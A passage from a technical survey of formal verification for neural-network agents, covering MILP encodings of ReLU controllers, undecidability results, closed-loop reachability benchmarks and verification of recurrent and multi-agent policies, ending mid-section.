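Such agents typically deal with positions, speeds and angles, which models of physical systems treat as real numbers, so even a starting speed "between 0 and 0.5" covers infinitely many states. Rounding every quantity to a grid would make the number of states finite, but the check could miss errors between the grid points, and the grid would soon be enormous. A drone with four rotors, a common test case, has 12 state variables, so a grid with only 100 values for each has 10²⁴ points. The protocol is also an obstacle. In ISPL it is a short list of rules, such as doing nothing once the acknowledgement has arrived. A network computes its action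 from trained weights, and the only general way to turn this into a list of rules would be to record the output for every possible state.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) avoids both obstacles for ReLU networks. It describes the network, its environment and the unwanted states by linear constraints, and a solver searches for a run that satisfies all of them.

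### The neural agent-environment system

Their model has three parts:

- an environment, which consists of a set *S* of states (lists of real numbers) and a transition function *t* that takes a state and an action and returns the next state
- a neural agent, whose action function *f* is a trained ReLU network that takes a state and returns an action
- a set *I* of initial states

One step takes the system from a state *s* to *t*(*s*, *f*(*s*)). The new state is the network's next input, so the system forms a closed loop. Applying the same step *n* times gives the state after *n* steps. The network's weights stay fixed because training ends before the analysis begins.

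The network takes the place of the protocol in an interpreted system, but the model is otherwise simpler. It has only one agent, which has no memory and receives the whole state of the environment as input. The properties to be checked are also simpler, namely whether the system can be in an unwanted state after a given number of steps, or whether the agent can take a certain action. Nothing in this model corresponds to the operators for knowledge and strategy.

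The method also requires the transition function to be piecewise linear, or made up of finitely many linear pieces. When the dynamics are not piecewise linear, as with a swinging pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues train a second ReLU network to approximate the environment, which introduces some error.

### A ReLU unit as linear constraints

A linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables. Solvers can quickly find values that satisfy them all or establish that none exist. The function a = max(0, z) does not fit this format, because it follows one line for negative z and another for positive z. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can express it with the help of a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1. If we know that z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four constraints are enough:

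- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ U·δ
- a ≤ z − L·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints give a = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. When δ = 0, the first and third give a = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. In both cases the remaining constraint has no effect. This encoding is known as the big-M method because it works with any sufficiently large constants.

The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which is already linear. The whole network therefore becomes a set of linear constraints with at most one binary variable per ReLU unit. The encoding is exact, as the constraints have a solution for a given input and output if and only if the network computes that output from that input.

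The program for checking *k* steps contains *k* copies of the constraints for the network and the environment, with the state at the end of each copy equal to the state at the start of the next. It also constrains the first state to be an initial state and the last to be an unwanted one. Any solution the solver finds describes a run from an initial state to an unwanted one, which is a counterexample. If the program is infeasible (has no solution), no run reaches an unwanted state after exactly *k* steps. Repeating the check for every smaller number of steps covers all runs of up to *k* steps.

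This procedure is sound and complete, but it can be slow. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a single step. A proposed starting state is easy to check by running the system from it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem in NP.

### A cart over two steps

One of their examples is a cart that weighs one kilogram and rolls on a track without friction. At each step the agent applies a force a for one second, which changes the position p and the speed u as follows:

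p′ = p + u + a/2  and  u′ = u + a

Suppose a cart's controller is a network with a single unit, a = ReLU(1 − u), which pushes the cart until its speed u reaches 1. The cart starts at position p = 0 with a speed between 0 and 0.5. We want to prove that p stays below 2 for the first two steps.

An obvious approach is to compute each quantity's range from the ranges of the quantities before it. The table compares these computed ranges with the true ones.

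| Quantity | Step-by-step intervals | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| First push | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Speed after one step | [0.5, 1.5] | 1 |
| Position after one step | [0.25, 1] | [0.5, 0.75] |
| Second push | [0, 0.5] | 0 |
| Position after two steps | [0.75, 2.75] | [1.5, 1.75] |

The intervals cannot rule out a position of 2 or more. The ranges for speed and push are each correct, but the intervals don't record how the push depends on the speed. They therefore allow a cart that starts at speed 0.5 to receive a push of 1, although the controller pushes that hard only when the cart is at rest.

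The MILP keeps this connection because the same variable for the starting speed, u₀, appears in every constraint that depends on it. The input to the first ReLU is between 0.5 and 1, so this unit is always active and needs no binary variable. For the second step, the intervals show that the input is between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives L = −0.5 and U = 0.5. The program is:

- 0 ≤ u₀ ≤ 0.5 and a₀ = 1 − u₀
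- p₁ = u₀ + a₀/2 and u₁ = u₀ + a₀
- z₁ = 1 − u₁
- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 0.5δ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 0.5(1 − δ)
- p₂ = p₁ + u₁ + a₁/2
- p₂ ≥ 2

The last line is the negation of what we want to prove. The other lines imply that u₁ = u₀ + 1 − u₀ = 1, so z₁ = 0 and a₁ = 0 whichever value δ has. The position after two steps is therefore 1.5 + u₀/2, which is at most 1.75. This contradicts p₂ ≥ 2, so the program is infeasible. The position after one step is at most 0.75, so p stays below 2 for both steps. The proof does not cover later steps, and the cart passes 2 during the third.

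A real solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of binary values. It first allows each δ to take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed version has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver stops. Otherwise it picks a δ, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and continues with both.

The constants L and U affect how much the solver has to branch. In the relaxed version of the cart program, the second push can be at most 0.25 (at δ = 0.5), so p₂ is at most 1.875 and the solver can stop immediately. If we had used −100 and 100 as the bounds for the second step, the relaxed push could be as large as 50 and p₂ as large as 26.75, and the solver would have to branch to reach the same result.

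### The NSVerify experiments

The 2018 paper came with a tool, NSVerify, which builds these programs and passes them to the commercial solver Gurobi. In the test case, an agent has to keep a pendulum upright by applying a turning force. It observes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and acts 20 times per second. The paper does not give the sizes of the network's layers, but the program for one step had 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, 246 of them binary. These figures include the small networks that approximated the sine and cosine in the physics.

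Gurobi solved the one-step programs in about 50 milliseconds. When the pendulum leaned left and was already moving left, NSVerify found a state from which the agent let it speed up beyond a given limit. In the mirror-image situation on the right, it proved that this could not happen. The trained agent therefore treated the two sides differently, and Akintunde and colleagues suggest that biased training data may be the cause. The counterexample in the paper starts at an angle of −0.049, outside the stated range of −π/8 to −π/16, so the details need some caution.

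For longer runs, they asked whether the pendulum could still be more than a small angle from upright after *n* steps. The program grows in proportion to *n*, but the solving time grows much faster:

| Steps | Binary variables (approx.) | Time, depending on the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 s |
| 3 | 738 | 0.3–1.2 s |
| 5 | 1,230 | 3–8 s |
| 8 | 1,968 | 77–150 s |

Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of simulated time, but that was enough to establish that the agent brings the pendulum close to upright from every starting state in the given range. Reaching smaller angles took more steps.

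Akintunde and colleagues knew of no other tool that could check a closed loop, so they compared NSVerify with four other tools on single networks without an environment. Given two hours for each of 81 problems, NSVerify solved 63%, while the most successful tool solved 69% and the least successful 30%. NSVerify had the shortest average running time, but it was only slightly shorter than that of Reluplex, which solved 53%.

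### Environments that can react in several ways

The same action does not always have the same effect. A pilot told to climb may pull up gently or sharply, and a robot on ice may slip sideways. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the transition function return up to a fixed number *b* of possible next states. The future can now branch at each state, as in MCMAS, so specifications can again use CTL.

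MCMAS can check such formulas without any limit on the number of steps because its models have finitely many states. The 2018 paper describes a similar procedure for neural agents, but their states are real-valued, so there may always be new states to add and the procedure may never stop.

Akintunde and colleagues proved that unbounded reachability is undecidable even when the environment is deterministic and there is a single initial state, so no algorithm can solve the problem in general. The full proof shows how such a system can simulate any Turing machine. It appears in the longer journal version, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*.

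A Turing machine has an internal state and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The proof stores the tape in the digits of two real numbers. Suppose the tape contains 1 2 **1** 1 2, with the head on the middle symbol. Reading outwards from the head, the left part becomes 0.21 and the right part 0.12. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the numbers change as follows:

- The left part becomes (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221.
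- Multiplying the right part by 10 gives 1.2. Its whole-number part, 1, is the symbol now under the head, and the remainder, 0.2, is the new right part.

The arithmetic is linear except for taking the whole-number part. A ReLU network cannot compute the whole-number part for all real numbers, because it jumps at each integer and the network's output is continuous. But the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so a number that begins with 1 is below 1.23, and the next number that can occur is 2. The network can change its output gradually between 1.23 and 2, where no inputs occur. Each step of the system performs one step of the Turing machine, and the system reaches a target state if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether this happens.

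It makes no difference whether the network or the environment does the calculation. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a simpler proof in which the environment merely copies the network's output into the next state. The network imitates a program with two counters, whose instructions can increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Such programs can also compute anything a Turing machine can. The state consists of the current line number and the two counters. To select the right instruction, the network must test whether the current line is, say, line 5, which a few ReLU units can do. For a whole number x, for example, ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is 1 if x = 0 and 0 otherwise.

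Three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough for this construction, so restricting the depth of the network or simplifying the environment does not make the problem decidable. Both proofs rely on numbers of unlimited size or precision. A controller that runs on a computer with fixed-length numbers has finitely many states, although usually far too many to search. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure for a class of environments that includes systems switching between several linear rules. It always finds a reachable target state if one exists, but it may run forever if there is none.

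### CTL with a limit on the number of steps

Akintunde and colleagues responded by limiting the specifications. Their bounded CTL has this grammar, where *k* is a fixed number:

φ ::= α | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | EXᵏ φ | AXᵏ φ

Here α is a linear inequality about the state, such as p + 2u < 5. EXᵏ φ means that φ is true after *k* steps on some path, and AXᵏ φ means that φ is true after *k* steps on all paths. The property "safe for the next *k* steps" is the conjunction of AX¹ safe, AX² safe and so on up to AXᵏ safe. The grammar omits "not" because negation can be moved inward through every operator. For example, "not on all paths" is the same as "on some path not". Inequalities must be strict because the checker negates the formula before encoding it, and MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities. In the cart example, this negation turned p < 2 into p ≥ 2.

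Checking bounded CTL is decidable and PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses logical puzzles of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", where each variable is true or false. The environment sets one variable per step, an A or E in the specification expresses "for every" or "there is", and the network evaluates the result. The upper bound is coNEXPTIME, the class of problems where a "no" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. These bounds do not settle the exact difficulty.

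Much of the difficulty comes from formulas with the quantifier E, which claim that some path reaches the goal. Refuting such a claim means showing that every path fails, and with *b* successors per state there can be *bᵏ* paths of *k* steps. A single unsafe run is enough to refute a claim that all paths are safe. That run is a short proof of the violation, so bounded safety is only coNP-complete.

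### One large program or many small ones

Even for safety, the solver has to consider every way the environment might react. The papers compare two encodings. The monolithic method builds one MILP with extra binary variables that select the reaction at each step. The compositional method builds a separate, smaller MILP for each sequence of reactions. With three possible reactions at each step, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A computer can solve the smaller MILPs one after another or in parallel, and it can stop as soon as one has a solution, because that solution is a counterexample.

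The main test was VerticalCAS, an experimental system that gives pilots advice such as "climb" or "do not descend" to avoid a collision. It consists of nine networks, one for each piece of advice the system could have given previously. Each has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs, and the system issues the advice with the highest score. In the model, the pilot can follow most advice with any of three accelerations. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The specification requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after *k* seconds.

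At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft always stays outside the 100-foot limit. At 22.5 feet per second, the checker found a run in which the system gives climb advice every second, but after three seconds the aircraft is less than 98 feet above the other aircraft. The two still have 22 seconds of horizontal separation, so this is not yet a near miss.

The times for the safe case differ greatly between the two versions of the work. The 2020 tool, NANESVerify, had a time limit of two hours per check, and its successor, VenMAS, had a limit of one hour in the 2021 experiments.

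| Steps | Monolithic, 2020 | One by one, 2020 | Parallel, 2020 | Monolithic, 2021 | One by one, 2021 | Parallel, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 2.9 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.12 s |
| 4 | timeout | 110 s | 40 s | 0.14 s | 0.26 s | 0.27 s |
| 6 | timeout | 2,174 s | 797 s | 0.18 s | 1.6 s | 1.7 s |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.48 s | 170 s | 172 s |

In 2020 the parallel method was clearly the best for this case. A year later the monolithic method proved safety for six steps in under a fifth of a second, which it had failed to do in two hours in 2020. The 2021 experiments used a somewhat faster computer and a newer version of Gurobi, but Akintunde and colleagues (2021) attribute the monolithic method's strength here mainly to tighter bounds on the variables. VenMAS also leaves out networks that cannot be in use at a given step. Running the small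 programs in parallel no longer helped, because VenMAS could discard them all using the bounds alone, without calling the solver.

The improvement does not extend to cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, where the bounds become looser and the solver has more work to do. At a descent rate of 40 feet per second, checking the tenth step took 29 minutes with the monolithic method, 36 with the parallel one and 53 with the small programs solved one by one. At 43.5 feet per second, all three methods ran out of time.

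Tight bounds are also harder to obtain in some environments. The 2021 paper includes an agent that crosses a slippery 3 × 3 grid with two holes, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. At each step the agent moves in the direction it chose or slips to one side. VenMAS proved that the agent never falls into a hole within ten steps, but found that it cannot guarantee reaching the goal in any number of steps tested. Checking safety over eight steps took 58 minutes with the monolithic method and about ten seconds with the compositional one. The monolithic program has to use bounds wide enough for all the squares the agent might be on, whereas each of the compositional method's small programs follows one exact path.

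### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Most current tools give up exactness to handle larger systems. They compute a set that contains every state the system can reach, and usually some it can't. If this set contains no unwanted states, the system is safe. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive, as with the intervals for the cart. These tools do, however, use much more precise descriptions than plain intervals.

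The annual ARCH-COMP event compares such tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers five tools for neural controllers, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four, on the same 12 benchmarks. VenMAS had taken part in an earlier round but was not among these four. The networks are small by the standards of modern AI, with at most 500 units in a layer, and most benchmarks cover between 10 and 50 decisions by the controller. The specifications require the system to reach a goal, avoid a danger or stay within limits, and none concerns knowledge or strategic ability.

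CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of the 23 benchmark variants with reported results, found violations in seven and left two undecided. For one of the 14, a pole balanced on a cart, it used a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. CORA needed less than 100 seconds for all but two variants. The slowest, a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds with one trained to be robust to small changes in its input. The way a network is trained can therefore greatly affect how easy it is to verify.

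VerticalCAS is one of the 12 benchmarks, but the organisers let tools that cannot handle all three accelerations at each step consider just one. CORA verified the descent rate of 22.5 feet per second as safe with the middle acceleration, but found a violation with the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. Each check took less than a quarter of a second, but only VenMAS's branching model covers every combination of the pilot's choices.

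*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, which combines ideas from exact and approximate methods. It computes linear upper and lower bounds for the network and the physics together and carries them through time. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, either by fixing whether a ReLU unit is active or by dividing the range of a state variable partway through the run. Graphics processors can then compute bounds for many parts at once.

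They tested it on 12 cases from the 2025 benchmarks, adapted to discrete time steps. The table shows some of the results, including those of OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, two tools based on MILPs.

| Case | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s | 111 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s | 984 s |
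| Unicycle model of a car | 50 | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s | 16,348 s |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
| Drone with four rotors | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |

Akinwande and colleagues count ten of the 12 cases as solved by CLIPPER, eight by CORA and four by each of the MILP tools. But the specification is false in four of the 12, and they count those cases as solved if the tool computes a set of reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications and CORA proved five, so CLIPPER leads by one case on these, compared with two overall. CORA was also faster on the unicycle and on both robot navigation cases.

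The gap between CLIPPER and the MILP tools is much larger. The MILP tools support only four of the 12 cases, mostly because their encodings require ReLU networks and many of the controllers use smooth activation functions. On those four, CLIPPER is between 3.5 and about 1,400 times faster. Changing from continuous to discrete time can also change the result. CORA verified a simple pendulum in continuous time in the 2026 competition, but the specification is false in the discrete version. The drone is hard only in discrete time, and CORA verified the continuous version in 33 seconds. Neither tool could verify the spacecraft docking case, whose controller has two hidden layers of 256 units.

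## Neural agents with memory, and properties without a time limit

The neural agents described so far receive the whole state of their environment and choose each action from that state alone. Many agents have less information. In Cart Pole, a standard test environment, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. If the agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but no speeds, it cannot tell from a single observation whether a slightly tilted pole is falling or swinging back up, and the two cases may need opposite pushes. To tell them apart, the agent needs to remember the previous angle and compare it with the current one.

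A recurrent neural network provides this memory. At each step it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it receives again as an extra input at the next step. In the basic version, the hidden state is

hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + V·oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, W and V are matrices of trained weights, and h₀ usually consists of zeros. A final layer turns hₜ into an action.

Two hidden units are enough to compute speed from a series of positions. One unit copies the current position, and the other copies what the first held one step earlier. After the positions 2, 5 and 9, the hidden state is (9, 5). An output layer that subtracts the second value from the first gives 4, the distance covered in the last step. Trained networks are rarely this simple, and it is usually hard to tell what a hidden state stores.

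The hidden state plays the same role as the memory variables that a modeller adds to an agent's local state in ISPL. But training determines what the agent remembers, and the hidden state consists of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values.

### Unrolling the network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) knew of no method for verifying neural agents with memory before the one they present in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network computes the same function as a longer feed-forward network, which has no feedback and contains a separate layer for each observation. Their tool, RNSVerify, "unrolls" the recurrent network into this feed-forward network, then encodes the result as a MILP, as for agents without memory.

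The encoding grows quickly because each action depends on all the observations so far. The unrolled network for the third action has three copies of the recurrent layer, and the one for the fourth has four. RNSVerify adds a complete new network at every step, so a run of eight steps needs 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies.

Each unrolled network also has to carry later observations through its early layers to the layers that use them. The tool offers two options: "input on start" multiplies every observation by its weights at the beginning and carries the results, while "input on demand" carries the original observations. In the test case, a pendulum agent with 16 hidden units, input on start carries 16 numbers per observation and input on demand carries two. The program for one step has 273 variables with either option. For eight steps, it has 11,130 with input on start and 4,970 with input on demand,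 while linear growth would give about 2,200.

Input on demand was faster in every test from four steps onwards. At eight steps it took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 240 to 693 seconds for input on start. RNSVerify also found a fault in the agent. Starting from a motionless, upright pendulum, the agent pushed it the same way three times in a row and let it fall. This agent observed both the angle and the angular velocity, so it could in principle have balanced the pendulum without memory.

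In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) removed the duplication with a recursive MILP that has variables for the hidden state. The constraints for step *t* refer to the hidden state from step *t* − 1, so nothing has to be recomputed from the beginning, and eight steps need only eight copies of the recurrent layer. The program grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for agents without memory.

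### Several agents and all of LTL

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, built on the recursive MILP to handle several agents and a much richer specification language. In their model, the environment's state *x* is a list of real numbers, and each step works as follows:

1. Each agent *i* receives an observation *oᵢ*(*x*), which may leave out part of the state.
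2. The agent's network takes this observation and its hidden state, and returns an action and a new hidden state.
3. The environment moves to one of the states in τ(*x*, *a*₁, …, *aₛ*), the set of states that can follow when the *s* agents choose these actions.

A state of the whole system therefore consists of *x* and the hidden states of all agents. Runs can differ because of the starting state or the environment's choices, but the agents never act at random. As before, all the functions must be piecewise linear or approximated by piecewise linear ones. The definition allows other architectures with a hidden state, such as LSTMs and state-space models, although the experiments use only simple recurrent networks.

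The specifications are LTL formulas whose basic facts are linear inequalities about the environment, such as p + 2u ≤ 5. The language has no operators for knowledge or strategic ability, but its temporal operators can be nested and have no time limit. For a robot and a charging station, FG near means that the robot eventually reaches the station and stays there, while GF near means that it keeps coming back.

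Checking bounded specifications is decidable, because any such formula reduces to a finite combination of inequalities about particular time steps, and a MILP can check each inequality. Checking formulas without a time limit is undecidable, even for agents without memory.

### Bounds first, exact constraints if needed

For bounded specifications, Hosseini and colleagues combine a fast method that may be inconclusive with a slower, exact one. The fast method, bound propagation through time, computes bounds step by step, like the intervals for the cart in the previous section, but it also bounds the hidden states. If all values within the final bounds satisfy the inequality, the inequality is true at that step. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

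They illustrate this with a small network. At every step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

The output z is also the network's memory. We want to show that z is at most 2. Since y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, y₁ − y₂ lies between −2 and 1. These bounds alone therefore allow z to grow by 1 at every step.

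| Step | Computed bounds on z | True value of z | Result for z ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | proved |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | proved |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 | unknown |

The bounds are too wide because they are computed as if y₁ and y₂ were independent. For y₁ to be 1, x₂ must be 1 and x₁ must be 0, which makes y₂ equal 1 too, so the two cancel out. In general, the difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. The difference is never positive, so z always stays at 0. The recursive MILP encodes the dependence between y₁ and y₂, as the MILP for the cart did, so it can prove z ≤ 2 at step 3.

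The bounds are useful even when they don't settle the question. In the example, they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU unit that computes y₂ never changes its input. The MILP can replace the unit with the equation y₂ = x₁ + x₂, which needs no binary variable. Over three steps, this reduces the number of binary variables from nine to six. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. Each binary variable removed can halve the number of cases the solver has to consider.

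### Checking an endless run with finitely many steps

Checking a fixed number of steps can settle some formulas that have no time limit. If every run reaches the charging station within ten steps, F near is true. If some run leaves the safe region at step seven, G safe is false. But no number of safe steps proves G safe, and a run that has not reached the station after a thousand steps does not refute F near.

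A lasso can refute a formula such as F near. It is a run that returns to an earlier state of the whole system without ever being near the station. The system can repeat this loop forever, so at least one run never gets near the station. The hidden states must match too. A robot that counts its laps and stops after the tenth is back in the same place after one lap, but its memory has changed, so this is not a lasso.

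The algorithm in the 2025 paper does not quite match this definition. It tests whether the set of states reachable at one time overlaps with the set reachable at an earlier time, but an overlap does not imply that any single run forms a loop. Suppose a ball starts at position 1 or 2 and moves one position closer to 0 at each step. It always reaches 0 within two steps. However, position 1 is both a starting state and a state reachable after one step, so the algorithm would report that the ball may never reach 0. If the software follows the algorithm as printed, some of its negative results for "eventually" formulas could be wrong.

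Hosseini and colleagues use inductive invariants to prove that a property φ is always true, written G φ. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all initial states and that no step can leave. If φ is true in every state of the set, G φ is true.

The cart from the previous section has a simple inductive invariant, the set of states with a speed between 0 and 1 at any position on the track. The controller pushes with force ReLU(1 − u), so a cart whose speed u is in this range has a speed of exactly 1 after the next step. Checking a single step is therefore enough to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.

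The table lists what each method can establish for at least some systems. The formula ψ R φ ("ψ releases φ") means that φ stays true up to and including the moment when ψ first becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | F φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ | G φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ |
| Lasso | none | F φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ |
| Inductive invariant | G φ, ψ R φ | F φ, ψ U φ |

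An invariant can refute F φ by proving that φ is always false. Together, the methods provide a way to prove and a way to refute each type of formula, but a search with any of them may find nothing.

### Why the search for an invariant can fail

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One search starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states the system can reach next, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts from all the states the model allows and computes where the system could be after each step. If φ is true in all of these states after *t* steps, they only have to check the first *t* steps from the real initial states.

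Both searches fail for the cart, even though its invariant is easy to find by hand. The cart keeps rolling, so its position is new at every step and the search from the initial states never ends. The search from all states includes carts that start faster than 1, which never slow down because there is no friction. The other methods also fail on the formula F(u > 1), which is false on every run. Checking a fixed number of steps cannot refute it, and there is no lasso because the cart never returns to an earlier position.

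The 2023 version of the check tests a given set of states directly, but it is also inconclusive here because it pairs every state in the set with every action the agent could take anywhere in the set. It therefore allows a push of 1 when the cart's speed is already 1. The same kind of mismatch made the intervals for this cart too wide.

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) met the same difficulty in adaptive cruise control, where a network brakes or accelerates a car to avoid hitting the car in front. They described sets of states by polyhedra, shapes with flat faces whose directions the user can choose. Boxes were too coarse and included crashes that could not happen. Octagons captured the distance between the cars but also their positions on the road, which grow forever, so the search never ended. The search succeeded once they chose directions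 that track the distance and ignore the positions.

With this choice, they proved that 20 of 22 trained controllers never cause a crash, each within 300 seconds. When they added a small error to the observations, they could prove this for only five. The other controllers may still be safe, because a failed search is inconclusive. The controllers were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory. Hosseini and colleagues describe their own work as the first to verify properties without a time limit, but it is the first only for agents with memory.

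### The 2025 experiments

In Lunar Lander, an agent fires its engines to land between two flags while the wind varies unpredictably. It observes its position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but not its speed. Hosseini and colleagues trained a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. They then checked whether the agent's angle was within a limit of 6, 9 or 18 degrees after *t* steps. The ranges in the table cover all three angle limits, and each run had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

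| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | New method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues report that for larger numbers of steps, their method is around ten times faster than the recursive MILP alone, but in their figures it is only about 1.5 times faster at five steps and between 3.5 and 4 times faster at ten. It is more than ten times faster only in the first few steps, where bound propagation can settle the question without a MILP. Most of the progress since 2019 comes from the recursive encoding, which is about 100 times faster than unrolling at five steps.

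For Cart Pole, they checked whether the pole's angle always stays below a limit and the cart always stays within one unit of the centre. The formula has no time limit. They tested three policies with limits between 4.5 and 18 degrees:

- With one recurrent layer of 16 units, the policy violated the formula for every limit, and each check took two to three seconds.
- With one layer of 32 units, the search from the initial states found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds. Two of the three checks with looser limits ran out of time, although a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees obviously also stays within 18.
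- With two layers of 16 units, the tool found invariants for all four limits in 5 to 12 seconds.

The last two policies have the same number of recurrent units, so the number of units alone does not determine how hard a policy is to verify.

These results are weaker than they look for two reasons. First, the printed formula limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. Second, three of the four invariants for the two-layer policy came from the search that starts from all states, which ended after one step. Taken literally, this would mean that a cart anywhere on the track is within one unit of the centre almost immediately, which is physically implausible because the track extends 4.8 units to each side. The software may start from a smaller set of states than the printed algorithm does.

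"Eventually" formulas were harder to check. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether a pendulum agent that observes only the position of the pendulum's free end always swings the pendulum close to upright at some point. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 checks. For the policy with two recurrent layers of ten units, three of the four checks timed out.

The experiments with several agents used an environment with as many landmarks as agents, either two or four. The agents have to spread out over the landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes everyone's position and has a policy with two recurrent layers of eight units. The specifications concerned only one of the agents and had time limits of up to nine steps:

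- χ: within *t* steps, the agent reaches a landmark and then stays near one for *t* steps.
- ξ: at every point in the first *t* steps, the agent will be near a landmark within another *t* steps.

Hosseini and colleagues report that χ was true and ξ was false, for both two and four agents. This cannot be right, because χ implies ξ. An agent that arrives in time and stays is also never more than *t* steps from being near a landmark. The results would be consistent if the labels had been swapped, which would mean that the agent keeps returning to landmarks but does not stay. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

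No experiment checked a formula without a time limit on a system with several agents, though the theory covers this case. The policies were also small, with at most 64 recurrent units.

### Work since March 2025

The later paper *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different method for the same problem. It represents sets of states as hybrid zonotopes, which use both continuous and binary variables, much as a MILP does. Its analysis runs forwards from the starting states and backwards from the states of interest.

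*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probabilistic methods because earlier approaches either make strong assumptions or scale badly. One earlier approach translates the trained network into a finite automaton, which ordinary model checkers could then check. But this means dividing the hidden state into regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, so the approach works only for small networks. Another computes backwards from unwanted states, but it requires a fully known, deterministic environment.

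As of July 2026, the limits of current methods were still most visible in recurrent policies and in systems with several learning agents, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). The two problems compound each other because agents often need memory to coordinate, and the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

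## Neural perception with programmed decisions

In the last two sections, a network chose the agent's actions. In many real systems, the network handles only perception. An autonomous car, for example, may use a network to interpret camera images and an ordinary program to calculate the steering angle from the result. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model for such agents, called the neural interpreted system, and a method for checking what groups of them can bring about.

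### Private states and percepts

Each agent's local state has two parts. The private state contains what the agent keeps track of itself, such as its speed. The percept contains what it last observed of the environment. Three functions determine how the agent behaves:

- The observation function is a neural network. It takes the agent's local state and the environment's state, and returns a percept.
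- The protocol is a programmed rule that maps each local state to the actions the agent may choose.
- The transition function, also programmed, takes the agent's local state and everyone's actions, and returns the next private state.

The environment has a protocol and a transition function but no percept. States can consist of real numbers, so there may be infinitely many of them. All the functions must again be piecewise linear so that they can be written as linear constraints.

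One cycle has three steps:

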